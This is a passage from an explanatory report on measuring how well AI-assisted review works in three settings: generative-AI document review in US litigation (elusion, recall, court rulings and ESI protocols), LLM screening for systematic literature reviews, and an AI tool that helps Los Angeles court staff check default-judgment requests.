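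The plaintiffs also demanded figures on aiR's performance, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking its answers. Beeler refused for two reasons. First, the two sides had already negotiated an order on electronically stored information (an ESI order) in 2023, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). It required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met that duty. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched. A party that wants this information has to identify a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the total of 204,444 documents, which Beeler held was not enough.

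The plaintiffs never challenged the use of aiR for final decisions on responsiveness, and nobody asked Beeler whether a language model should make them. She ruled on keywords and performance figures, so Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, somewhat overstates the ruling by calling Schulte the first federal decision to accept generative AI for this purpose. Beeler's order also binds no other court, and a judge who saw evidence of a gap in the documents could decide differently.

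As a magistrate judge in New York, Peck wrote Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), the first court opinion to approve TAR. He held that lawyers could use it in suitable large cases if they followed a reasonable and proportionate process with quality control. Many lawyers had doubted that courts would allow it, and Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, quote his assurance that lawyers no longer had to fear being the "guinea pig". Beeler did not cite the opinion in the aiR dispute, but Peck sees her order as an extension of it. Her order extends it more clearly on quality control than on transparency. Berman and colleagues note that Peck also wrote in Da Silva Moore of a need for transparency about the technology's "black box", but the Schulte plaintiffs learned that people would check samples, not what the samples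 showed.

### What a sample of rejected documents can show

To estimate elusion, someone who knows the case codes a random sample of the documents that the AI marked not responsive, ideally without seeing the AI's answer. Multiplying the elusion rate by the number of rejected documents gives an estimate of how many responsive ones the AI missed. If F is the number of responsive documents found, N the number rejected and E the elusion rate, then

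recall = F / (F + E × N)

Suppose the AI rejected 100,000 documents, and lawyers find 12 responsive ones in a sample of 1,200. Elusion is 1%, so the AI missed about 1,000 responsive documents. Recall depends on how many responsive documents it found.

| | Many responsive documents found | Few responsive documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Documents rejected | 100,000 | 100,000 |
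| Estimated elusion | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated number missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 50% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 84–95% | 37–66% |

The intervals are wide because they depend on just 12 missed documents in a sample of 1,200. The true elusion rate could plausibly range from about 0.5% to 1.7%, which means between 520 and 1,740 missed documents. The intervals also leave out any uncertainty in the number of relevant documents found. In a workflow like LinkedIn's, where nobody reads everything the AI accepts, lawyers would have to estimate that number from another sample.

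Elusion is low in both columns because most of the rejected documents had nothing to do with the case. In a real example, the Redgrave comparison, the managed review had elusion of about 3% but recall of only 64%. A lawyer who hears that elusion was 1% should ask how many responsive documents the review found.

The people who code the sample also affect the result. A reviewer who can see that the AI marked a document "not responsive" may go along with it, which would make elusion look lower than it is. A protocol that the two sides in an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers filed in Massachusetts on July 20, 2026, attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), guards against this. It covers conventional TAR and asks for samples from three groups:

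- 400 documents that the review found responsive
- 400 that a person read and marked not responsive
- 1,200 that nobody read because the software had excluded them

A lawyer who knows the case then receives the 2,000 documents mixed together, with no sign of where each came from or how it had been coded. Estimated recall is the number of responsive documents found, divided by the total of those found, those that people rejected and those that nobody read. Unlike the quality check on the Redgrave managed review, this check also samples the documents that people rejected.

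The Zelis protocol sets a minimum recall of 70% but also requires the two sides to consider what the missed documents contain when judging whether a review was adequate. One email in which an executive admits to fixing prices matters more than twelve copies of a routine invoice, even though it adds only one document to the count of misses. The producing side therefore has to tell the other side which documents in the sample were missed.

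Checking samples from each of aiR's categories, as LinkedIn planned, is a sensible way to look for errors. In the earlier study by Keeling and colleagues, 19% of the documents that aiR labeled borderline were responsive, compared with under 2% of those it labeled not responsive. But lawyers have to weight the results by the size of each category, or a small borderline group will distort the overall figure. If they rewrite the prompt because of what they find and run it again, they also need a new sample to measure the result, because they adjusted the prompt to fix the errors in the old sample.

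### Orders and agreements that ask for more

Two days after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district let a requesting party see some of the documents the other side had rejected. In Federal Trade Commission v. Uber Technologies, Uber was using conventional TAR, and its reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. The FTC thought the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly, while Uber said its search terms were broad. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Judge Thomas Hixson said there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive in the first set used to train the software. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because Uber's deadline for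 producing documents was 11 days away.

A sample of 300 is enough to expose a serious problem. If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected 5% of these documents, the FTC could expect to find about 15 errors in the sample. If it found none, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The sample would not measure the review's final recall, because it came from the training documents, not the documents the software later rejected.

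The FTC asked for documents, which are more useful than an elusion estimate because the FTC could apply its own reading of "responsive" to them. An estimate depends on the producing side's reading, and the Redgrave data showed how far two groups of lawyers can differ on that. aiR has no training set to sample, so the nearest equivalent in Schulte would have been a sample of the documents that aiR rejected. The FTC's suspicion also rested mainly on a number that looked too low. The two rulings differ partly because LinkedIn had complied with a disclosure rule the parties had agreed on. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where no such agreement exists, as they have for years with TAR.

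The most detailed requirements come from the parties' agreed ESI protocol in James v. Cerebras Systems, a class action in the same district over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. Judge Robert Illman entered the protocol on July 7, 2026, and eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) summarises its terms. Each side must disclose the AI models it uses, every prompt, which documents the AI cannot handle, and how people will review those documents. It must report any later change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents that the AI rejected, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and elusion must not exceed 3%.

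The usual worst-case formula turns that confidence level and margin into a sample of about 2,400 documents, of which up to 72 could be responsive without exceeding the 3% cap. Even with a sample that large, a review can meet the cap and still miss a large share of the responsive documents when they are rare. For example, if the AI marks 10% of a collection of 204,444 documents (the number in Schulte) as responsive, all of them correctly, and elusion is 3%, recall is 79%. If it correctly marks only 3% as responsive, recall is 51% at the same elusion. A team could avoid this by also agreeing on a minimum recall.

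Minerva26 contrasts Cerebras with Schulte as a sign that two judges in one district have opposite instincts about generative AI. But Illman was approving terms that both sides had already accepted, so the protocol doesn't show what he would impose on a party that objected. An earlier dispute, Tremblay v. OpenAI in July 2024, gives a better idea. The parties disagreed about whether to validate searches by recall or by elusion. According to the law firm Sidley's case summary, Illman ordered the producing party to disclose its end-to-end recall, the share of all responsive documents in the collection that the whole process identified.

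End-to-end recall matters for any workflow like LinkedIn's. If the search strings kept 80% of the responsive documents and aiR found 90% of those, end-to-end recall would be 72%. Sampling the documents that aiR rejected would measure only the 90%. To measure what the search strings missed, someone has to sample the documents that did not match them. According to Minerva26, the Cerebras protocol lets the requesting party do this when the other side combines search terms with AI.

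In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal considered AI review in Gormsen v. Meta Platforms (*Ruling (Disclosure)*, 2025), a claim for about £3 billion on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million UK Facebook users over Meta's use of their data. Mills reports in *The Use of AI in Disclosure* that the Tribunal neither required nor forbade AI. It did not consider AI review experimental when used to supplement human review, or generally inappropriate when people apply strict tests and checks. But it acknowledged Meta's concern that tools based on language models might not cope with a case of this size and complexity.

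The Tribunal described AI as a help to human reviewers, so it accepted a smaller role for AI than LinkedIn had given it. It went further than Beeler in two other respects. It recognised that cheaper review may change how large a search is reasonable, but added that the tools also cost money, take staff time and do not suit some documents. It also warned Meta that it might later order the company to disclose its instructions to reviewers. The Tribunal's rulings do not bind the High Court, which approved predictive coding, the older name for TAR, in two cases in 2016.

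### Who should see the error rate

Only the producing party can measure elusion, because only it has the rejected documents. Under Schulte, the other side has to identify a specific gap before it can see the figures, but most of the evidence of a gap is in documents it has never seen. ComplexDiscovery suggests some ways round this, such as comparing the production with documents from other sources and looking for missing custodians or email threads. If a supplier hands over an email from a LinkedIn executive that LinkedIn's own production lacks, the plaintiffs have something specific to show a judge. These methods work best when a whole conversation or a whole person's files are missing. They would be poor at detecting that aiR had misread an instruction and rejected one kind of document throughout the collection, particularly if nobody outside the company had copies.

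The argument against disclosure starts from the principle that a party usually knows best how to search its own files. Toal and colleagues argue that an opponent who wants to audit the process should have to produce evidence that responsive material is missing, whatever technology the other side used. Information about the search rarely bears on who should win the case, and lawyers could spend months arguing about sample sizes. Disclosing prompts raises a further problem because they resemble the written instructions lawyers give to human reviewers, which courts generally protect as work product (material lawyers prepare for a case). Berman and colleagues say courts have not yet decided whether the same protection covers prompts, and they advise lawyers to label prompts as work product.

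These objections apply more to prompts, which may reveal how lawyers see their case, than to elusion estimates, which reveal very little about that. Reporting an estimate also takes almost no effort once a party has run the test. The stronger objection to sharing the estimate is that the other side will probably dispute it, and a judge would then have to decide whose reading of "responsive" was right. Uber argued that its training documents were protected as work product, but Hixson rejected the argument. He pointed out that if marking a document not responsive made it protected, marking it responsive would too, and no party would ever have to produce any documents.

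Minerva26 advises negotiating for disclosure at the start of the case, because the Schulte plaintiffs could not get by motion what the Cerebras parties had agreed to share. Negotiation works when both sides want information from each other, but an individual suing a large company has few documents to offer in exchange and may have less bargaining power. The Northern District has at least said that the subject belongs in the negotiations. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that in Andersen v. Stability AI in March 2025, the court found it appropriate for an ESI protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures".

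Much of the commentary on Schulte comes from law firms that advise producing parties and from companies that sell review software. Both benefit if courts demand little disclosure, so their approval is weak evidence that the decision struck the right balance.

### What the lawyer certifies

Even if the other side never sees the test results, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign the response to a document request, certifying that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery notes that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. In a conventional managed review, the lawyer who signs has usually read only a small part of the collection and relies on the reviewers' instructions, training and quality checks.

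When aiR makes the decisions, the inquiry consists mainly of writing and testing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records of both. The lawyer should be able to explain why the prompt defined responsiveness as it did, how many documents people sampled from each category and what they did about the errors. These are harder to verify than a citation in a brief, which a lawyer can look up before signing, and they require some statistics. In the table above, a lawyer with the smaller number of responsive documents could truthfully report 1% elusion while missing half of them. Signing based on that figure alone would be hard to defend as a reasonable inquiry, because the lawyer had the numbers needed to calculate recall.

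A reasonable inquiry does not guarantee a complete production. The Zelis protocol, which ties its quality checks to Rule 26(g), says perfection is neither required nor possible. Low recall may be acceptable if the missed documents are duplicates and finding the rest would be expensive, but the lawyer needs to have looked at some of them to know that. Schulte does not require lawyers to share the results of these checks, but a judge may ask for them if the other side later finds a specific gap.

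## Literature screening for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Researchers search databases with deliberately broad terms, which can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. They then screen the records by reading each title and abstract to decide whether to get the full paper. Traditionally, two people judge every record independently and settle disagreements through discussion or by asking a third person. If they wrongly exclude a study, it is left out of the review because nobody reads the full paper, and there is no opposing side with a reason to look for what is missing, as there is in a lawsuit.

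Two people screen abstracts because one person working alone misses too many relevant studies. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite an estimated 13% risk that a single person screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study. They suggest that AI could reduce that risk by acting as the second reviewer.

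### Where AI enters

When AI is the second screener, the model and a person each judge every record, and a person reconciles their decisions, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) suggests. The model's wrong inclusions do little harm, because someone will reject those studies after reading the full paper. The model should judge the records without seeing the person's decisions, because having it check finished work may achieve little. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted 39 errors in data that a person had extracted from studies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two. That was a different task and a model from 2024, but the result suggests that a second check does not always help.

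AI can also be the first filter. It can rank the records for people to read in order, as in continuous active learning, but it is difficult to know when to stop reading. The field's main guidance calls the usual stopping rules "largely overconfident", as quoted in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the software vendor Nested Knowledge. Alternatively, a language model can reject the records it classifies as irrelevant, and people read only the rest.

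The arrangement that saves the most human work has two models screen everything and sends a person only the records on which they disagree.

### People and models on the same 1,131 records

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models during a real review of research on the social meaning of gaze. A scoping review maps a broad field, so its criteria are often looser than those of a drug review. The criteria in this review were also hard to apply, because a paper can describe eye tracking at length without considering what a look means socially.

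Figalová, who led the review, screened all 1,131 records. Four psychology students also screened the records, dividing them among themselves. Three models then screened the records in seven runs through ordinary web interfaces, using a prompt based on the same screening manual. Records marked "include" or "unclear" counted as kept.

| Who screened | Records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
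| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| The same procedure repeated | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 records | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of about 100 records | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 records | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

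GPT-5.4 did about as well as the human reviewers when it received the records in files of about 100. Gemini 3.1 had the highest recall, but it found only three more eligible studies than the lead reviewer and kept 164 more records for someone to read in full. When Gemini 3 received all the records at once, it did barely better than a random selection of the same size.

The same model could therefore be as good as a trained reviewer or much worse, depending on how the team gave it the records. Figalová and her co-authors did not vary the conditions one at a time, so they do not claim that file size caused the difference.

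### Why the recall is only "operational"

The recall figures are shares of 316 studies that Figalová confirmed as eligible by reading the full papers. The team fetched a paper only if the lead reviewer, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run in files or the Gemini 3 run in files had kept it. This selected 922 papers, and the team could obtain 859 of them. Nobody read the papers behind the 209 records that all four had rejected, so an eligible study among them does not count as a miss for anyone. Figalová and colleagues call the result operational recall for this reason.

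Some of the 209 rejected records appear to have been relevant. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of them, and on a second look two of the 13 deserved a full reading. If the 209 contained 20 eligible studies, the lead reviewer's recall would be 78% instead of 82.9%. Checking a random sample of the rejected records, as legal reviewers do with elusion samples, would have given an estimate of how many eligible studies they contained. Figalová had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began, and the study did not test the accuracy of that step.

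The method also favours some screeners over others. Gemini 3.1 ran after the team had fixed the list of papers, so it could get no credit for a study that only it would have found. The lead reviewer probably benefited, because her reading of the criteria also decided which papers were eligible. Seven eligible studies were each kept in only one of the nine sets of decisions, and in six cases that set was hers. As in the Redgrave comparison, which also relied on a single expert, a second judge might have decided some cases differently.

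### Routing by disagreement

When models disagree about a record, it can be sent to a person even if each model is confident in its answer. This works less well when the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each miss 10% of eligible studies. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 1% of these studies (0.10 × 0.10) and disagree on another 18%. A person who judges those disagreements correctly brings recall to 99%. If the models miss exactly the same studies, they never disagree on an eligible study, so none is flagged for a person to check and recall stays at 90%, the same as with one model.

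Real models fall somewhere between. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

share missed by both = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two screeners each miss 10% of eligible studies, the share they both miss is 1% plus 9% times r, where r is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5% of eligible studies without any disagreement to flag the error, over five times as many as if their misses were independent.

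The gaze study reports enough counts to calculate the overlap for several pairs. In the table below, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 refer to the runs that used files of about 100 records. The last column assumes that whoever settles the disagreements never rejects an eligible study.

| Pair | Eligible studies both missed | Expected if misses were independent | Records in dispute | Best possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
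| GPT-5.4 and its repeat | 40 | 9 | 94 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 13 | 433 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 and the students | 20 | 10 | 294 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer | 9 | 9 | 326 | 97.2% |
| The lead reviewer and the students | 6 | 10 | 308 | 98.1% |

Running GPT-5.4 twice left a person only 94 records to check, but the two runs shared 40 misses, a correlation of about 0.68. Pairing it with Gemini 3 lowered the correlation to about 0.17 and the shared misses to 21, but the two models disagreed on 433 records, 38% of the total. A short queue takes less time to review, but it may be short because both runs are wrong about the same records.

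All the shared misses are minimum counts, again because nobody checked the 209. The count for the two human workflows is probably the biggest underestimate, because a study that both missed was counted only if one of two AI runs kept it and the lead reviewer accepted the full paper after rejecting its abstract.

### Other evidence on shared errors

Other reviews have produced conflicting measurements. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models agreed closely with one another, although their decisions were often wrong. Their agreement was 0.864 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that combining the models would gain little. The agreement figure includes records that the models correctly rejected, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they miss the same relevant records.

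*Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025) combined up to 13 models, which differed considerably in the papers they classified wrongly. Only one relevant paper would have been lost, and human evaluators found it ambiguous too. Using all the models also let through more irrelevant papers. Every model was more than 90% accurate, which may explain part of the contrast.

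*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined disagreements between researchers and models across six software engineering reviews and over 1,000 papers. The recurring causes were key terms with unclear boundaries, too much weight on keywords, and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. An unclear term in the criteria can mislead every model, however many are used. The paper recommends running several models and concentrating human checks on borderline cases. That should catch many errors, but it may miss those that all the models share, because these cases may not appear borderline.

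Running one model repeatedly can be even less informative than it was for GPT-5.4. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* reports a test in which a model gave identical answers at three settings for output randomness. Routing by disagreement among those runs would have sent no answers to a person, including any wrong ones.

Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used the method in a real review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. A DeepSeek model and a Mistral model screened the abstracts without seeing each other's answers, and a person checked disagreements and doubtful cases. Of the 1,105 records with abstracts that had received an "include" label, the person saw 303, keeping 80 and rejecting 223. The other 802 went forward automatically. Human review removed many false inclusions,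 but these counts cover only records labelled "include", so they don't measure how many eligible studies both models rejected.

### What Cochrane and its partners ask for

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health evidence, issued a 2025 position statement on AI use jointly with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, review authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of their review. They remain responsible for the result, must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments, and should keep human oversight.

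More detailed guidance, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), sorts AI uses into categories. For some tasks, such as drafting text, people must check the output itself. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* places screening under "requires validation within the review". Cochrane explains that for tasks in this category, review authors may use the output if they test the tool on their own review and find it adequate, for example comparable to human performance. The guidance therefore does not forbid AI from excluding records alone. In a teaching example, Flemyng and Lenkewitz allow a tool that performs acceptably to make the screening decisions, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision.

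Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job* that the field has no agreed threshold for acceptable performance, so CESAR, a Cochrane trial planned for roughly 15 review updates, has had to set its own. The trial will stop using a screening tool if its measured sensitivity (another name for recall) falls below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval falls below 95%. GPT-5.4's 82.6% in the gaze study would pass the first test but fail the second, because the upper end of its interval is only about 87%. Both human workflows would fail too. The gaze study's criteria were unusually hard, so the comparison is unfair to all three, but it shows how demanding a 95% target is.

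The interval rule is easy to pass when there is little data. A tool that found 17 of 20 eligible studies would have a measured sensitivity of 85% and an interval reaching about 97%, so it could continue. The trial includes both fully automated and semi-automated methods, according to slides on the National Academies website. Cochrane was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026.

### Should AI exclude records alone?

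The best argument for letting AI decide is that human screening is a less reliable standard than the tradition of double screening suggests. The two human workflows in the gaze study each missed more than one in six of the confirmed studies. Screening took the lead reviewer about 20 hours and the students about 27, while each GPT-5.4 run in files needed an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. If AI doesn't make the decisions, a team with a policy deadline may have one tired person do all the screening, or search fewer databases.

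Larger validation work gives some support for AI screening. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026), a preprint on a two-year research programme, reports sensitivity of 89–98% and specificity (the share of ineligible records correctly rejected) of 68–89% for titles and abstracts. In a review with 100 eligible studies and 5,000 ineligible records, reviewers would lose 2 to 11 eligible studies and read 550 to 1,600 irrelevant papers. This 2–11% loss is below the 13% estimate for a single person, but the figures come from different reviews and nobody has shown that the tasks were equally hard.

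The argument against letting a model exclude records on its own depends less on average recall than on which studies it misses. Losing five small trials at random from a hundred will seldom change a conclusion. But a model that misreads one criterion can remove every study that uses an unfamiliar term, and those studies may have different findings from the rest. Which studies are lost can also vary by chance. The two GPT-5.4 runs had almost the same recall, yet 29 eligible studies passed screening in only one of them. Figalová and colleagues conclude that an unvalidated model should not exclude records on its own in a conceptually complex review where missing studies would have serious consequences.

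They object to unvalidated use, but validation is hard in the reviews where screening takes longest. If 100 of 5,000 records are eligible, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten. A model that keeps all ten could still miss about a quarter of all eligible studies. Measuring sensitivity precisely would require people to screen most of the collection, which would remove much of the time saved.

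The case for using AI as the second screener is stronger. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together kept 97.2% of the confirmed studies, compared with 98.1% for the lead reviewer and the students, and left 648 records to read in full instead of 647. Using GPT-5.4 would have saved the students' 27 hours but missed three more studies. The result depends on the lead reviewer, whose own judgment set the standard, and GPT-5.4 paired with the students kept only 93.7%. A team mapping a broad field might accept either figure. For a review of a drug's rare side effects, where two or three studies may hold most of the evidence, a second person is still worth the time.

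## Default judgments in Los Angeles: checking AI recommendations against cited evidence

*Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019) explains that when a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and gets no answer by the deadline, it usually asks the court for a default judgment. That judgment can let the company take part of the person's wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice that a claim is defective.

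In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured how well those staff checks work and then tested an AI tool meant to improve them. They studied claims by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from the original lenders. California law requires a debt buyer to document the debt before it can win by default. The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 debt requests a year to its staff. Its attorneys have about four minutes per request to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

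The audit covered 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students checked each file independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the audit used their majority view as its standard. By that measure, the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required corrected paperwork in 32%. The sample included 92 randomly drawn requests for judgment (the paper also gives the number as 96). The court refused none of these on any ground the audit covered, although six had disqualifying defects.

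Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may grant over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. That fits 4% of 30,000, but 4% of the sample is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. The standard is also uncertain in places, since annotators disagreed in 12% of the cases about whether the file proved the date of the last payment.

Even so, Stanford's Rhode Center, which helped build the tool, says Los Angeles is a national leader because court staff check these requests at all. Checking 30,000 requests a year takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each, and would take about 7,000 hours at the annotators' 14 minutes.

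### How the Default Assistant works

The tool, called the Default Assistant, tests each case against seven requirements, which it splits into smaller yes-or-no questions. It works in five steps:

1. Software converts the filings, some of them scans, into text and stores each page separately.
2. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old one) copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the answer.
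4. A matching program looks for each quote or table in the filing, replaces the model's copy with the original wording, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The model reads what remains and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

In one example, the tool checks whether the complaint states when the defendant last paid. It answers "satisfied" and quotes a sentence from page 2 that gives the date as December 4, 2022. A reviewer can confirm that in seconds. Separate questions cover whether a sworn declaration supports the date and whether the company sued within four years of it. If any answer is "not satisfied", the whole requirement fails.

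The fourth step prevents the tool from citing a passage that does not exist. It cannot ensure that the model interpreted the passage correctly or that the second step retrieved the right pages. If the tool reports "not satisfied" because it found no evidence, the reviewer has no quote to check and may have to search the file to find out whether the evidence is there. A wrong "satisfied" can be harder to notice, because the quoted sentence may be genuine even though a table 30 pages later contradicts it.

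The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, a commentary that discusses the tool, argues that a court should be able to see what a system reviewed and why it flagged or missed an issue. Citations show the evidence behind an answer, but a list of the retrieved pages would also help a reviewer judge whether the search was wide enough.

### The trial

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. Each student then had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 real cases. Everyone used the same website and the same checklist of requirements, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations and citations.

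The comparison uses 204 case reviews with the tool and 204 without it. With the tool, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. That works out to about 5.8 minutes for all seven requirements without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. The paper does not explain why it compares 408 reviews when 66 students with 12 cases each would have produced 792.

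| Requirement | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, with the tool | Accuracy, tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment stated, sworn to and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt (chain of title) | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
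| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the first three requirements but not for the other four. The time savings were significant for all requirements except chain of title and agreement to the debt.

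The paper suggests it may be the first study of people using AI on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) had already reported a randomised trial in which newer AI tools improved the quality and efficiency of legal work. According to Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025), one of those tools based its answers on retrieved legal sources. But students in that trial completed six legal assignments, which is different from checking a file against fixed rules.

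### Which errors the tool removed

A reviewer can miss a defect, which harms the person being sued, or mark a requirement as unmet when the file satisfies it, which delays a valid claim. The published recall and precision figures can be used to work out how many errors of each kind the students made.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed, unaided | Missed, with the tool | Wrongly rejected, unaided | Wrongly rejected, with the tool |
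|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Written-off balance | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the tool made 76 fewer mistakes, mainly because they rejected paperwork that was in order 68 fewer times. They also caught 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 without the tool, but six of the eight extra catches came from a single requirement.

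That requirement was that the request match the complaint, and overall accuracy on it had barely changed. With the tool, students found 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11, but they also wrongly rejected five more valid requests, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. (The paper's text attributes the change in recall to one or two cases, but its percentages imply six.) For someone whose creditor is asking for too much money, the increase in defects found was the tool's most useful result.

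Recall on the debtor's address fell from 0.68 to 0.63, a difference of one missed defect out of 19. Differences this small can easily reverse. In an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), recall on the written-off balance fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the tool. In the later version, which uses a slightly smaller set of cases, it rose from 0.79 to 0.86. Neither change is good evidence of how the tool affects recall on that requirement.

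The most serious defects, those for which the court should have refused the case outright, were rarer still, appearing in only 11 of the 204 reviews. Unaided students rejected eight of the 11 and students with the tool rejected nine. The students also wrongly rejected valid cases on these grounds, about 35 times without the tool and 18 times with it. Even with the tool, two-thirds of the rejections on these grounds were wrong by the study's standard.

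### When the tool was wrong

The tool's standalone accuracy implies that it gave a wrong recommendation on roughly 100 of the 1,428 requirements reviewed (204 reviews of seven requirements each). To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues compared how aided and unaided students judged the requirements the tool got wrong. The unaided students had not seen the recommendations, so their answers show how often a reviewer would have been right without the tool. As a hypothetical example, if unaided students were right on 15 of 20 such requirements and aided students on 12, the tool would have misled the aided group on three.

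Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but they still tended to do slightly worse than unaided students on the requirements it got wrong. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had judged correctly. The differences were small for each requirement but appeared across several. Students still over-relied on the tool despite its citations, even though they had used it for only a few hours.

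Worledge and colleagues made the same comparison for the tool's correct recommendations. The aided students generally accepted these, including many on points the unaided students got wrong. This gain was larger than the loss from over-reliance.

The aided students also rejected good advice. They made 91 mistakes. If they corrected more than half of the tool's 100 or so errors, at least 40 of those mistakes must have come from overriding correct recommendations. In the first section's formula, their catch rate was above 50% and they wrongly reversed about 3% or more of the correct output.

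Because of those two effects, the students and the tool together were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool alone did better than the students who used it at checking whether the request matched the complaint. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the tool helps reviewers than that reviewers improve on the tool. The court has other reasons to keep people in charge, since a judge has to answer for the judgment.

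### Finding and verifying

Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help is worthwhile where people can verify an answer faster than they can find one. The time savings mostly fit this. They were largest for payment dates, addresses, balances and declarations, which can be anywhere in a long file. The tool saved little time on agreement to the debt, because a reviewer already knows where to look for a contract or statement. It also saved less on chain of title, where the reviewer has to work out whether a series of sales connects the original lender to the company suing.

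Suppose a reviewer takes t seconds to find an answer unaided and v seconds to check a cited one, but in a share d of cases the citation doesn't settle the question and the reviewer has to search anyway. The average time with the tool is v + dt, so the tool saves time only if v is less than (1 − d)t. The trial's unaided students took about 49 seconds per requirement. If checking a citation took 20 seconds and a third of the answers still needed a search, the average would be about 36 seconds, close to the 37 that the aided students took. If two-thirds needed a search, the average would be about 53 seconds, longer than without the tool.

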